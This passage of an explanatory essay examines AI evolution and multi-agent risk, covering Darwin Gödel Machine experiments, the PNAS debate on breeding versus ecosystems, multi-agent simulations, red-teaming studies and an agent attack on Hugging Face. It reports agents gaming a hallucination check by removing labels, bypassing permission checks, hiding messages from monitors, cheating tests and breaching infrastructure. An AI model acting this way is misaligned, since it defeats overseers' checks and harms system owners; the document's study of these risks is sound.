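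These runs were short by later standards. The longest, at 2.86 billion steps, would have taken about two days on the larger computers Ray used. One run that favoured large programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions, with no obvious limit on size. But the problem remained after Tierra, and in 2025 researchers still called designing systems that produce endless novelty a "grand challenge".

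### Language models as a source of variation

Language models weaken the argument that code is too fragile to evolve. A model trained on software can read a program, work out what it does and write a change that is likely to run. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes earlier research that used such models as "intelligent mutation operators". Selection can act on these changes too, since Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be random.

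As a hypothetical example, suppose an improvement takes three changes, and the program has to keep working after each one. If a random edit leaves the program working one time in a thousand, all three edits will succeed about once in a billion attempts. If a language model's edit leaves it working half the time, all three will succeed about once in eight attempts.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) tested the approach on AI agents that write code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version uses tests instead of proofs.

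The system began with one simple agent, built around a language model from 2024. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its test results, proposed a new feature and edited a copy of its own code to add it. The researchers' software then tested the new agent on programming problems. It discarded any agent that no longer ran or could no longer edit code, and added the rest to the archive.

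The best agent solved 50% of the problems in one test set, compared with 20% for the original agent. Its new features included more precise editing and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. When only the original agent, and not its descendants, made the changes, progress soon slowed. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only the top scorer would have discarded them.

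The code around the language model evolved, but the model never changed, and its abilities limited the system's progress. The process was also slow. One run took about two weeks to produce 80 agents, whereas Tierra produced hundreds of programs in minutes.

The agents could not alter the test problems or the rule for picking parents, which the researchers chose, but they could still exploit the score. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents whose language model would stop inventing the results of tools it had not used. The software labelled each real use of a tool and lowered an agent's score if the same labels appeared in the model's own text. After only two rounds of changes, one agent got a perfect score by removing the labels, which it had been instructed to leave alone, so the check could no longer detect invented results. That agent could not see the checking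 code, and the researchers found that such tricks were more common when agents could see it.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determined what each agent should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which agents can edit that procedure too. In a typical run out of five, the best agent reached 71% accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The first agent scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain was trivial.

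The researchers took editing procedures that had evolved on paper reviewing and robot control and used them to improve agents that graded mathematics solutions. Scores typically rose from zero to 63% within 50 rounds, whereas the original procedure typically produced no improvement. But a system that started from scratch on the grading task reached 61% after 200 rounds, compared with 64% for one that started with the evolved procedures. The evolved procedures therefore sped up early improvement, but there is little evidence that they raised the final score.

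The *Hyperagents* experiments also separate the effect of the population from that of the language model. With the same model but no archive, each agent replaced its parent, and the typical score on paper reviewing stayed at zero. Having a population of earlier versions to build on therefore made a large difference. The model's ability still mattered, because it had to write changes that worked.

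Researchers again set the test and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Preliminary experiments also let agents modify that rule. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet show unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly on how its descendants perform, but people chose that criterion too.

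None of these experiments combined working program changes written by a language model with selection like Tierra's, in which nobody chooses what gets copied. *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, describes evolution without human control as a far greater risk than breeding by people. Critics dispute how close AI is to evolving without human control.

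## Whether AI systems are still bred by people

In 2026 PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published an exchange on whether AI systems could soon evolve without human control. Both sides think this would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much it helps that people still choose which systems to copy.

### Competition as natural selection

The exchange grew out of Hendrycks's argument, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), that competition between companies subjects AI systems to natural selection. The systems differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and the ones customers prefer become more common, which meets Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks added that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

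For example, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. It will therefore sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. Similarly, an agent that is hard to remove because it is involved in so much of a company's daily work is more likely to be running a year later than one that anyone can switch off.

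Hendrycks's evidence that competition erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger, but nobody could inspect its decisions in the same way. This suggests that developers will give up a safety property for better performance. The example doesn't show that the winning systems become selfish, since AlphaZero only played board games.

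### Selection by people

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions also cover dog breeding, where people choose which dogs have puppies. But the claim that selection favours selfishness is based on animals in the wild. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding.

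On this view AI systems are domesticated, because people control their reproduction. Developers at OpenAI decided what to build and release after the language model GPT-4, which did not produce its successor by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Developers also have good reason to weed out systems that deceive or disobey. But domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be deadly, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

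Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition has made some products safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

This works best when customers can see the failure. People hear about plane crashes, but a client may never find out that an AI agent's report contains invented figures, and may keep using the agent because its reports are cheap and confident. Boudry and Friederich accept that engineers understand AI systems less well than aircraft, and reply that farmers bred crops and animals for most of history without understanding genes. But breeders can select against a harmful trait only if they notice it, and farmers sometimes got unpleasant surprises,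 such as potatoes that turned out to be poisonous.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Müller and colleagues drew a similar distinction between a breeder scenario, in which people decide which AI systems to copy, and an ecosystem scenario, in which the environment rather than people determines which systems persist and spread. Tierra was a small, contained example of the ecosystem scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the breeder scenario because researchers chose its tests, but Müller and colleagues think such systems are moving AI closer to the ecosystem scenario.

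Müller and colleagues argue that the ability to evolve may be a more important milestone than general intelligence. A system well below human level might start a line of descendants that keep improving, which even a brilliant system could not do unless someone copied it. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper, made the related argument that robots with only the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, especially if many of them cooperated as ants do.

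They also suggest that evolvable AI could become a "major transition in evolution", such as the change from single cells to many-celled bodies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that AI is becoming more complex and that teams of agents are starting to act as units, but notes that similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

Breeding may also protect people less well from AI than from farm animals. Selecting cows for milk yield doesn't make their descendants better at opening gates. But developers select AI systems for problem-solving ability, and people have kept control of animals largely by being better at solving problems. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of the paper's authors works, selecting for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

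### Selecting for one thing and getting another

This argument assumes that ability and resistance to control are correlated traits, so selecting for one also changes the other. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, showed that correlated traits can cause trouble even in a very simple population of AI agents.

Each run had 20 agents, all built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question: multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

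In one market, each wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, so an agent that was right less than 80% of the time would lose money on average. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created its replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

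| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Agents removed at random | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the second market, agents that worked through the problem wrote more and so lost money faster, although nobody selected for wrong answers. An agent using 309 tokens per answer would go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one using 160 would last until the seventeenth. Some of the surviving instructions told the agent not to write a single word. The rewriting alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, because accuracy did not fall when the researchers removed agents at random.

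The agents did not know how the market paid them, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been pursuing money. The language model also stayed the same throughout, so the change came from selection in the population rather than from more capable machines.

However, the experiment was designed to produce this result. Researchers already knew that language models make more mistakes in arithmetic when they write out less of their working. Customers who checked the answers would also have stopped paying for them. Pilgrim and colleagues show that selection can quickly change a trait nobody selected for, but they did not test whether more capable systems are harder to control.

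### Chess programs

In a July 2026 comment in PNAS, condensed from a longer essay, Boudry argues that AI systems don't have to become harder to control as they become more capable. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for strength, and that the programs now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. Boudry thinks a drive for survival or dominance doesn't appear just because a system becomes more capable; someone has to program it, or blind selection has to produce it over thousands of generations.

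In their published reply, Müller and colleagues refer to a general trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how easy it is to control, without mentioning chess.

Chess programs have become stronger without becoming harder to control, but they can use their strength only to choose a move. If an AI agent can browse the web and run code, the skills that make it useful may also help it get around a restriction. Selecting for ability could then weaken control even if the agent has no wish to dominate anyone. Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same tools and restrictions and counting how often each model gets past the restrictions.

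### Deception without a motive

Müller and colleagues think deception could give AI systems leverage over people. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that language models only appear to deceive. They learned from text by people who sometimes lie, so they produce lies where a person might. Deception in nature, such as a moth's misleading wing pattern, helps the deceiver's genes spread, but Boudry argues that a language model gains nothing comparable once it is in use.

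Boudry and Friederich had also considered an AI system that behaves well only because it knows people are selecting for good behaviour. They replied that such a system must already have selfish aims to hide, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

But deception can spread without selfish aims. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. If deceiving the evaluators adds to a system's success, selection favours deception as well as ability. Suppose an honest system would score 70 points, and a slightly worse one would score 65 but gains another 10 by exaggerating its results. The second system is favoured with 75 points, although neither system has any aims. Programs in Avida similarly came to behave differently during a test, because the test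 filtered out those that did not.

Boudry notes that AI companies retrain models that appear to deceive people, so deception should make a model less successful, but this applies only to deception the companies detect. Harris suggests reducing the problem by rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgement. The score would still have to measure what people want, since the arithmetic agents were also selected by an objective rule.

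### Resistance and the malware record

Removing AI systems that already evolve on their own could make the remaining ones harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance, in which a treatment that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose one in 10,000 copies of a program has a way of hiding. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and the population then grows back. Each clean-up makes hidden copies 50 times more common relative to ordinary ones.

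| Clean-ups so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of copies that can hide | 0.01% | 0.5% | 20% | 93% |

This can happen only if the copies vary, unlike those of the worms described earlier, and if the population recovers between clean-ups. If defenders push the reproduction number below one for the hidden copies too, the whole population will die out.

Boudry accepts the argument about resistance and thinks AI systems will probably start reproducing in the wild at some point, by accident or because someone releases them. But Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Malware authors and defenders have competed for decades, and defenders have updated their protection long before a virus could infect every computer. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. If AI systems did spread in the wild, defenders could use obedient AI systems to hunt them down.

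Müller and colleagues do not answer this objection in their reply. But the malware record is weaker evidence than it seems. People write most malware, and Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as only a marginal case of natural selection. The record mainly shows that defenders can keep up with human attackers. Whether they could keep up with evolving AI would depend on the capability as well as the number of AI systems on each side.

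An arms race can also do a lot of damage without ending in collapse, as NotPetya did. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against a lasting loss of human control than against repeated, costly disruption.

### What precaution supports

Müller and colleagues apply the precautionary principle, arguing that if some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that current AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, which they think could make the ecosystem scenario possible. However, copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions.

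Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of not using a technology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry still accepts that the case for caution is stronger when a catastrophe would be irreversible.

This disagreement matters more for some policies than for others. Both sides support banning the release of AI agents that replicate themselves. Such a ban would probably block few useful products, since few need an agent that copies itself without permission. But Müller and colleagues also want central human control over AI reproduction, which the HUN-REN Centre says must be "absolute and complete". That would be hard to reconcile with letting anyone download and modify a model. The precautionary principle alone isn't enough to determine whether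 the added safety would justify restricting that access.

The two sides also disagreed about a comparison with COVID-19. Müller and colleagues asked in their April paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry replied that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI systems have not. Müller and colleagues answered that their comparison was about the routes by which such diseases reach people, which were known beforehand and which regulators could have restricted. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects the routes to dangerous AI to be just as hard to predict.

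### Thousands of breeders

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone can then download the model, retrain it on new examples or merge its weights with another model's. In the April paper, Müller and colleagues argued that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread.

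Boudry replies that people are still breeding AI systems even when many different people do the selecting. In the Middle Ages, thousands of people with their own preferences bred dogs and crops without a central plan, often without realising that they were changing them. People who choose AI models for their ability to hold users' attention or attack computers are breeders too, and Boudry attributes the resulting harm to their aims. Boudry also thinks that a wide range of preferences makes it less likely that all models will become selfish in the same way.

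The published reply argues that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare failures. For example, a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but would happen about ten times in a million uses. The reply does not return to the question of many selectors.

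Boudry answers that animal breeders also judged by what they could see. But a breeder who overlooked a fault in one dog put one litter at risk, whereas thousands of people can run copies of a faulty model on the same day. If the copies merely share the fault, the risk is common exposure. Selection adds to the danger if the fault also makes the model more popular.

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems becomes less sharp when applied to openly released models.

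| | Model that only its developer runs | Openly released model | Tierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to make a copy? | The developer | Any user | Nobody; programs copy themselves |
| Who decides what to select for? | The developer, influenced by customers | Many users with different aims | Nobody |
| Who can remove every copy? | The developer | Nobody, once copies have spread widely | The person running the simulation |

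People still breed openly released models, as Boudry argues, because users decide which models to download, merge and retrain. But no one controls the whole process, as Müller and colleagues point out. If a popular version turns out to be harmful, its developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but other people may keep using and modifying the old one.

Merging models mixes their lines of descent, and Boudry and Friederich think this gives natural selection less influence. But merging can also help a trait spread faster. As Open Forum explains, bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. Similarly, someone might merge a model that is good at law with one that flatters its users, and lawyers might then download the merged model for its legal skill and get the flattery too.

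Openly released models could gradually become less like bred animals and more like organisms in an ecosystem. For example, one company might install software that switches to the most popular version of a model each night, and another might set up an agent that retrains that version and publishes the result. If enough people relied on tools like these, models could spread and change without anyone choosing between them, even though people had set up every tool.

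AI systems could also choose which variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems planning their own improvement would be acting with foresight rather than undergoing blind selection, but that foresight would not keep people in control. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which compares mathematical models of evolution, found that a population adapts faster when the systems generate and select their own variants, provided they learn well enough. Such systems may also move faster towards harmful behaviour if people have given them the wrong objective.

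### Can a deployed system form a lineage?

In their July 2026 response to the April paper, Rana and Singh think regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they can measure it. They propose checking an AI system, together with the software and services around it, for five properties. Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic agents make a useful test case because they ran on a commercial model and the researchers recorded how their population changed.

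| Property | An office agent that has it (invented example) | The arithmetic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | It starts more copies of itself when it is busy | No; the researchers' software created new agents |
| Inheritance | New copies receive its notes and tools | Yes; new agents received altered versions of earlier instructions |
| Variation | It rewrites its own instructions | Yes; a language model rewrote the instructions |
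| Selection | The company keeps the copies that make the most sales | Yes; bankrupt agents disappeared |
| Access to its surroundings | It can use a browser and rent computers | Almost none; its only tool submitted answers |

The arithmetic agents evolved with only three of the five properties. They didn't need to copy themselves, because other software copied them, and they didn't need a browser. The two missing properties matter mainly for whether a population could keep evolving after people tried to stop it. The researchers could end this experiment by switching off their software, but ending it would be harder if each agent could rent computers and start copies there.

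A regulator should therefore look at which properties a system has instead of just counting them. These properties also depend on how the language model is deployed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could lack all five when it answers a single question, but have several when a company gives it a lasting memory, a cloud account and permission to start other agents.

Rana and Singh give the example of Continual Harness, a research system in which an agent revises its instructions, memory, skills and helper agents while it works. These revisions provide variation and lasting changes, but the agent is still a single changing system rather than a population. It would begin to form a lineage if its revised versions started new agents and the more successful versions started more of them.

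A bad habit can pass down such a lineage without anyone intending it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One keeps no record of the trick, so it is lost. The other saves it as a reusable skill and gets a high score, so it uses the skill again, and a model later trained on its work may learn the trick too. A security check before the agent saves a new skill could stop this at the start.

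Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record where each version's instructions, memories and tools came from. They would forbid agents to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require developers to test that agents can be shut down. They also propose that developers be able to revoke any version of an agent. This could work for agents that run on a company's own servers, but a developer can't revoke a copy of an openly released model that runs on someone else's computer.

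## What groups of AI agents have done together

The experiments described so far mostly used simple programs, or agents that never dealt with one another. There is now some evidence about AI agents that do interact, from simulations, a small field trial, a social network and one serious security incident. Each case raises three questions:

- Did interaction cause harm that one agent would not have caused alone?
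- Did the group adapt or replicate?
- Would less capable agents have done the same?

### Fifteen simulated scenarios

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 small simulations of what might go wrong when language-model agents work together. Several involve the kinds of conflict and collusion that Hammond and colleagues describe.

| Kind of problem | Scenarios |
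|---|---|
| Agents pursue their own interests | Sellers keep prices high; two agents take over a cheap resource; nobody takes the unattractive tasks; an agent misreports what it knows; a seller exploits what it knows about a buyer |
| The group reaches a bad judgement | A majority overrides experts; agents defer to a mistaken authority |
| The group is badly organised | Negotiators cannot agree without a mediator; agents stick to outdated instructions; nobody asks the user to clarify a request; workers duplicate one another's work; agents leave their assigned roles |
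| Other | Agents overload a shared server; agents hide messages from a monitor; a message changes meaning as agents pass it on |

In each scenario, Huang and colleagues gave a few agents a task and decided in advance what would count as a failure. They varied conditions such as the agents' instructions, who could see which messages, or the price of a resource, and usually ran each version three to ten times. Agents could respond to one another during a run, but nothing carried over to the next run and no agents replicated.

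In the pricing scenario, three sellers offered identical goods that cost 10 to make. They set prices for ten rounds and could message one another. The cheapest seller won each sale, so competition should have pushed the price down to about 10. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more.

The sellers colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when told to value long-term profit, and in three of five when also given a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. Even if all three sets of instructions were equally likely to produce collusion, one of them would account for at least three of the four cases about 23% of the time.

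The result was much clearer in a medical scenario, in which five agents handled a patient's case in turn. The second agent recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines supported. The third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. The fourth checked for problems such as allergies, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

In the first ten runs, the final plan always followed the guidelines, even though the agent acting as the senior doctor gave mistaken advice. Huang and colleagues then did ten more runs in which they told the last two agents that the senior doctor was highly experienced, but also warned them that authorities can be wrong. The final plan was wrong in all ten of these runs, a difference far too large to be chance.

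Most of the scenarios do not compare the group with a single agent. One exception used ambiguous requests, such as a trip to Springfield, a name many towns share. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, always asked for clarification when it handled such requests alone, but as the first agent in a chain it never asked and passed on a guess instead.

The first agent's role was to turn the request into a plan for the others, and it made its guess before any other agent had sent a message. Its role is therefore a more likely cause of the harm than interaction between the agents. Researchers could test this by giving a single model the same role and instructions with no other agents present.

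Cooperation between some agents can also harm others. In one scenario, three agents each needed ten hours on a shared processor, which was cheap for only 20 hours. An agent that finished the first part of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other finish both their jobs, leaving the second unable to finish.

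Huang and colleagues count this as monopolisation. But under the scenario's rules, no agent would have finished its job if they had all kept to the original order. The first parts of the three jobs would have used 18 of the cheap hours, and none of the agents could have afforded the second part at the higher price. The alliance was unfair to the second agent, but it completed two jobs.

Some of these failures require very little ability. In the server scenario, five agents shared 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the requests exceeded 20 in total, the server sharply reduced everyone's share. If all five agents requested 4 units, each would get 4, but if all five requested 8, each would get only 2. None of the instructions that Huang and colleagues tried completely eliminated the overload. Programs that always request 8 units would cause the same problem,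 and a limit of 4 units each would prevent it in both cases.

Ability mattered more in a simulated warehouse, where one agent took items from the shelves and a faster one packed them. Agents lost points when idle. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, kept to its packing job in all ten runs, even as it lost points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took over some of the other agent's work in nine of ten. This counted as a failure in the study, though it might be useful in a real warehouse. Both models are well behind the best current ones, so the rates may differ for today's agents.

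### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six agents in more realistic conditions. They gave the agents email accounts, access to a chat service, lasting memory and extensive control over their own virtual computers. Two agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave (red-teaming).

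Most of the paper's eleven main cases needed only one agent and a persuasive person. For example, one agent refused to give a researcher a Social Security number from an email, but revealed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. Another disabled its owner's email program to protect a stranger's secret, although the message containing the secret was still on the mail server.

A researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages and ask a follow-up question each time. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. It began with a question about how agents coordinate and became a joint project to write rules for coordination. Flux also set up a recurring task to check for new messages from Ash.

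Each message led to one more, so the reproduction number was about one, and the exchange neither grew nor died out. It used only 60,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. It also needed little intelligence, since two out-of-office auto-replies can keep answering each other in the same way.

The researchers designed this test after an earlier exchange seemed to be getting out of control and the agents' owner shut one of them down. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the agents talking.

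Bad practices could also pass between agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules stored in a document that the researcher could edit, and then added harmful ones. Following the new rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the document to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to. Harmful rules could spread through a population this way, but the case doesn't show Jarvis obeying them or passing them on.

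Useful knowledge spread in the same way. An agent called Doug taught another, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug later warned Mira that a researcher's requests looked manipulative, and Mira, which had been complying, agreed to stop. In a separate test, an agent refused to publish a disguised message meant to spread instructions to other agents. Cutting the links between agents would stop warnings like Doug's as well as harmful rules.

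A second agent is not always an independent check, however. In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. But they checked it by asking their owner through the account that the impostor had supposedly taken over, and each treated the other's agreement as further evidence. If the claim had been true, both would have been wrong. Doug and Mira ran on the same model, and this common exposure may explain why they made the same mistake.

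Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, not to estimate how often they happen. A small study is enough for that, since one failure proves a weakness exists. But it can't show how a population of thousands would behave, or how often agents would fail if nobody were trying to trick them.

The agents were also less independent than they might sound, because people started most of their actions and the software for scheduled tasks often failed. The agents could adapt by changing their own instructions and memory, but the study records none that copied itself.

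### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, similar to Reddit, that opened in late January 2026. Within weeks its homepage listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). These totals imply that over a million agents had never posted, so the active population was much smaller than 2.8 million.

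*MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 AI agents over a month, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes from other agents and that their later posts moved further from the personalities in their profiles. This is a simple form of adaptation to other agents.

The same study found more conflict in discussions that began with hostile posts, although agents usually withdrew from arguments instead of escalating them. One hostile agent may provoke others, but a controversial topic could also make several agents hostile independently. Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting discussions of the same topic with either a hostile or a friendly post.

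*Form Without Function* (2026) found much less social interaction than the agents' activity suggested. Agents seldom returned one another's attention and hardly ever argued, and votes were a poor indicator of a post's quality. Changes to firm rules in the agents' instructions altered their behaviour overnight, including how much they posted and how much spam appeared. Their similar vocabulary and flattering tone did not change. The study attributes these to the underlying language models, so agents can sound alike without having influenced one another.

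Studies also differ in how they describe people's role. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) says no human users take part in the interactions. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files containing agents' instructions on what to believe, how to behave and when to post. Some people also got around the checks meant to keep humans out, and used the site for large campaigns of spam and hidden instructions to agents.

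It is hard to tell how much of the activity people steered. Some owners specify almost everything their agent does, while others give it a lot of freedom, and the resulting posts can look the same. If an agent posts a threat against people, for example, its owner may have asked it to.

Moltbook is therefore better evidence that people can use many agents to cause a nuisance than that agents become dangerous when left to themselves. Less capable agents would probably have caused much of the same trouble, since spam takes little intelligence and *Form Without Function* found that the agents' instructions mattered more than their abilities. An agent with access to its owner's email or bank account could do more harm if it followed instructions hidden in a post, but that would depend on what its owner had allowed it to do.

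### The July 2026 incident

The best evidence that a large group of agents can cause serious harm is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, the attack compromised parts of the company's infrastructure and involved about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were sharing messages.

OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they formed something like an organisation. They shared tools and findings, asked one another for help and divided large problems into smaller ones. One agent became an important coordinator and issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The agents it assigned work to often delegated part of it to others. Investigators examined the records of 30 agents and traced work received by nine of them back to this coordinator.

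The agents were taking a test, and many were looking for ways to cheat. They may not have learned this from each other, because copies of the same model are likely to respond similarly to the same difficult task. But communication let them combine their efforts, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Common exposure to a task can therefore make interaction more dangerous, since agents that already share an aim need little persuasion to work together.

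The group grew by recruiting agents that were already running. More than 50 joined within hours, and about 1,200 took part over the following days. Crawley and Tanaka's model of critical population size counts such recruitment as growth, but it cannot continue once there are no more agents to recruit. The incident therefore doesn't show that a group of agents could obtain computers and keep growing on its own.

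It is also weak evidence about simple machines. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI research model, according to *Povestea celor 12 zile în care OpenAI a pierdut controlul*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea. A simple program can pass on a message, but it can't read an unfamiliar request, work out how to help and give part of the job to another program.

The number of agents may still have been essential. The best test would be to give the same models the same tasks in a secure environment, with and without communication. If the models succeeded only when they could communicate, the harm would depend on both their ability and their interaction.

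Libertatea reports that OpenAI discovered the attack after 12 days and stopped most of the unauthorised activity within three more days. OpenAI was slow to notice the group's behaviour, but there was no lasting loss of control.

### Advanced AI made of many limited agents

The agents in the July incident were already highly capable. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers whether a group of more limited agents could become highly capable by working together. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. The paper argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills, none of which has general intelligence on its own, rather than as the single system researchers usually imagine.

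Suppose someone wants a report on a company's finances. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find the company's published accounts. A third extracts the important figures, and a fourth calculates the trends. The first agent then writes the report. The group can do the whole job even if each member can only do part of it. With enough agents and skills, a network might be able to do most kinds of intellectual work.

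The main argument that specialized AI agents could form a capable network is economic. A powerful general model may cost more than a task is worth, so companies have a reason to use cheaper specialists. Common communication standards make it easier for these specialists to find and hire one another. The network's abilities could grow gradually as people add agents, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks.

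If such a network became generally intelligent, people might not notice. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but the agents in a network might belong to many companies, and tests of each one might find nothing unusual. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

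This possibility blurs the meaning of "before advanced AI". A network of limited agents would not count as advanced AI under the definition given at the start, but if it could do the same work, it could pose many of the same dangers. Whether the resulting harm came before or after advanced AI would depend on whether we judged each agent separately or the network as a whole.

It isn't always clear what counts as a single system. If a company sells a main agent and 20 helpers as one product, customers will probably think of them as one AI system. If 21 companies own the same agents and charge one another for their services, the agents look more like a market, even though they may do the same work.

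The disconnection test described earlier still works here. If disconnecting the agents removed their general ability, any harm they caused together would be a risk from a population of machines, whether or not people call that population advanced AI. But that harm would not support the claim that a population can cause the same harm even when nothing in it, including the network as a whole, is highly intelligent.

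### Coordination costs

One objection to the patchwork proposal is that coordinating takes time and money, which may limit what a large group of agents can do. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. If every pair had to communicate, the agents would soon spend more effort communicating than doing useful work. A central coordinator reduces the number of links, but the other agents then have to wait for it.

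The simulations by Huang and colleagues give examples of these costs. In one, an agent divided a market-research report for a coffee shop among three workers. Some of their work overlapped in all 18 runs, even when the request was fairly clear. The overlap was worse when the workers could also see the user's original request.

Information can also get lost as agents pass it to one another. In another simulation, one agent interpreted a technical report about a product, a second used the interpretation to write an advertisement, and a third polished the advertisement without seeing the report. The researchers identified 61 changes in meaning across 15 runs, including 32 omissions and 24 exaggerations. For example, an advertisement might say a watch is ready for the beach when it is only waterproof in a pool.

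Small losses can add up when a task passes through a long chain of agents. If each handoff had a 95% chance of preserving everything important, a task would have an 86% chance of getting through three handoffs intact, but only a 36% chance of getting through 20. Agents can check their work against the original request, but this takes more time and computing power.

A mediator can help agents with conflicting goals agree. Huang and colleagues had three agents with conflicting cultural requirements plan a festival. Without a mediator, only one of the three groups came close to full agreement, and it did not stay close consistently. When another agent suggested compromises, all three groups reached agreement within a few rounds and kept it.

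Tomašev and colleagues accept that high costs could keep the network small and delay a patchwork AGI. But they argue that AI agents have advantages over human organisations. Agents can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and one coordinator may be able to communicate directly with every member instead of going through layers of managers. Agents that are copies of the same model are also less likely to have conflicting aims.

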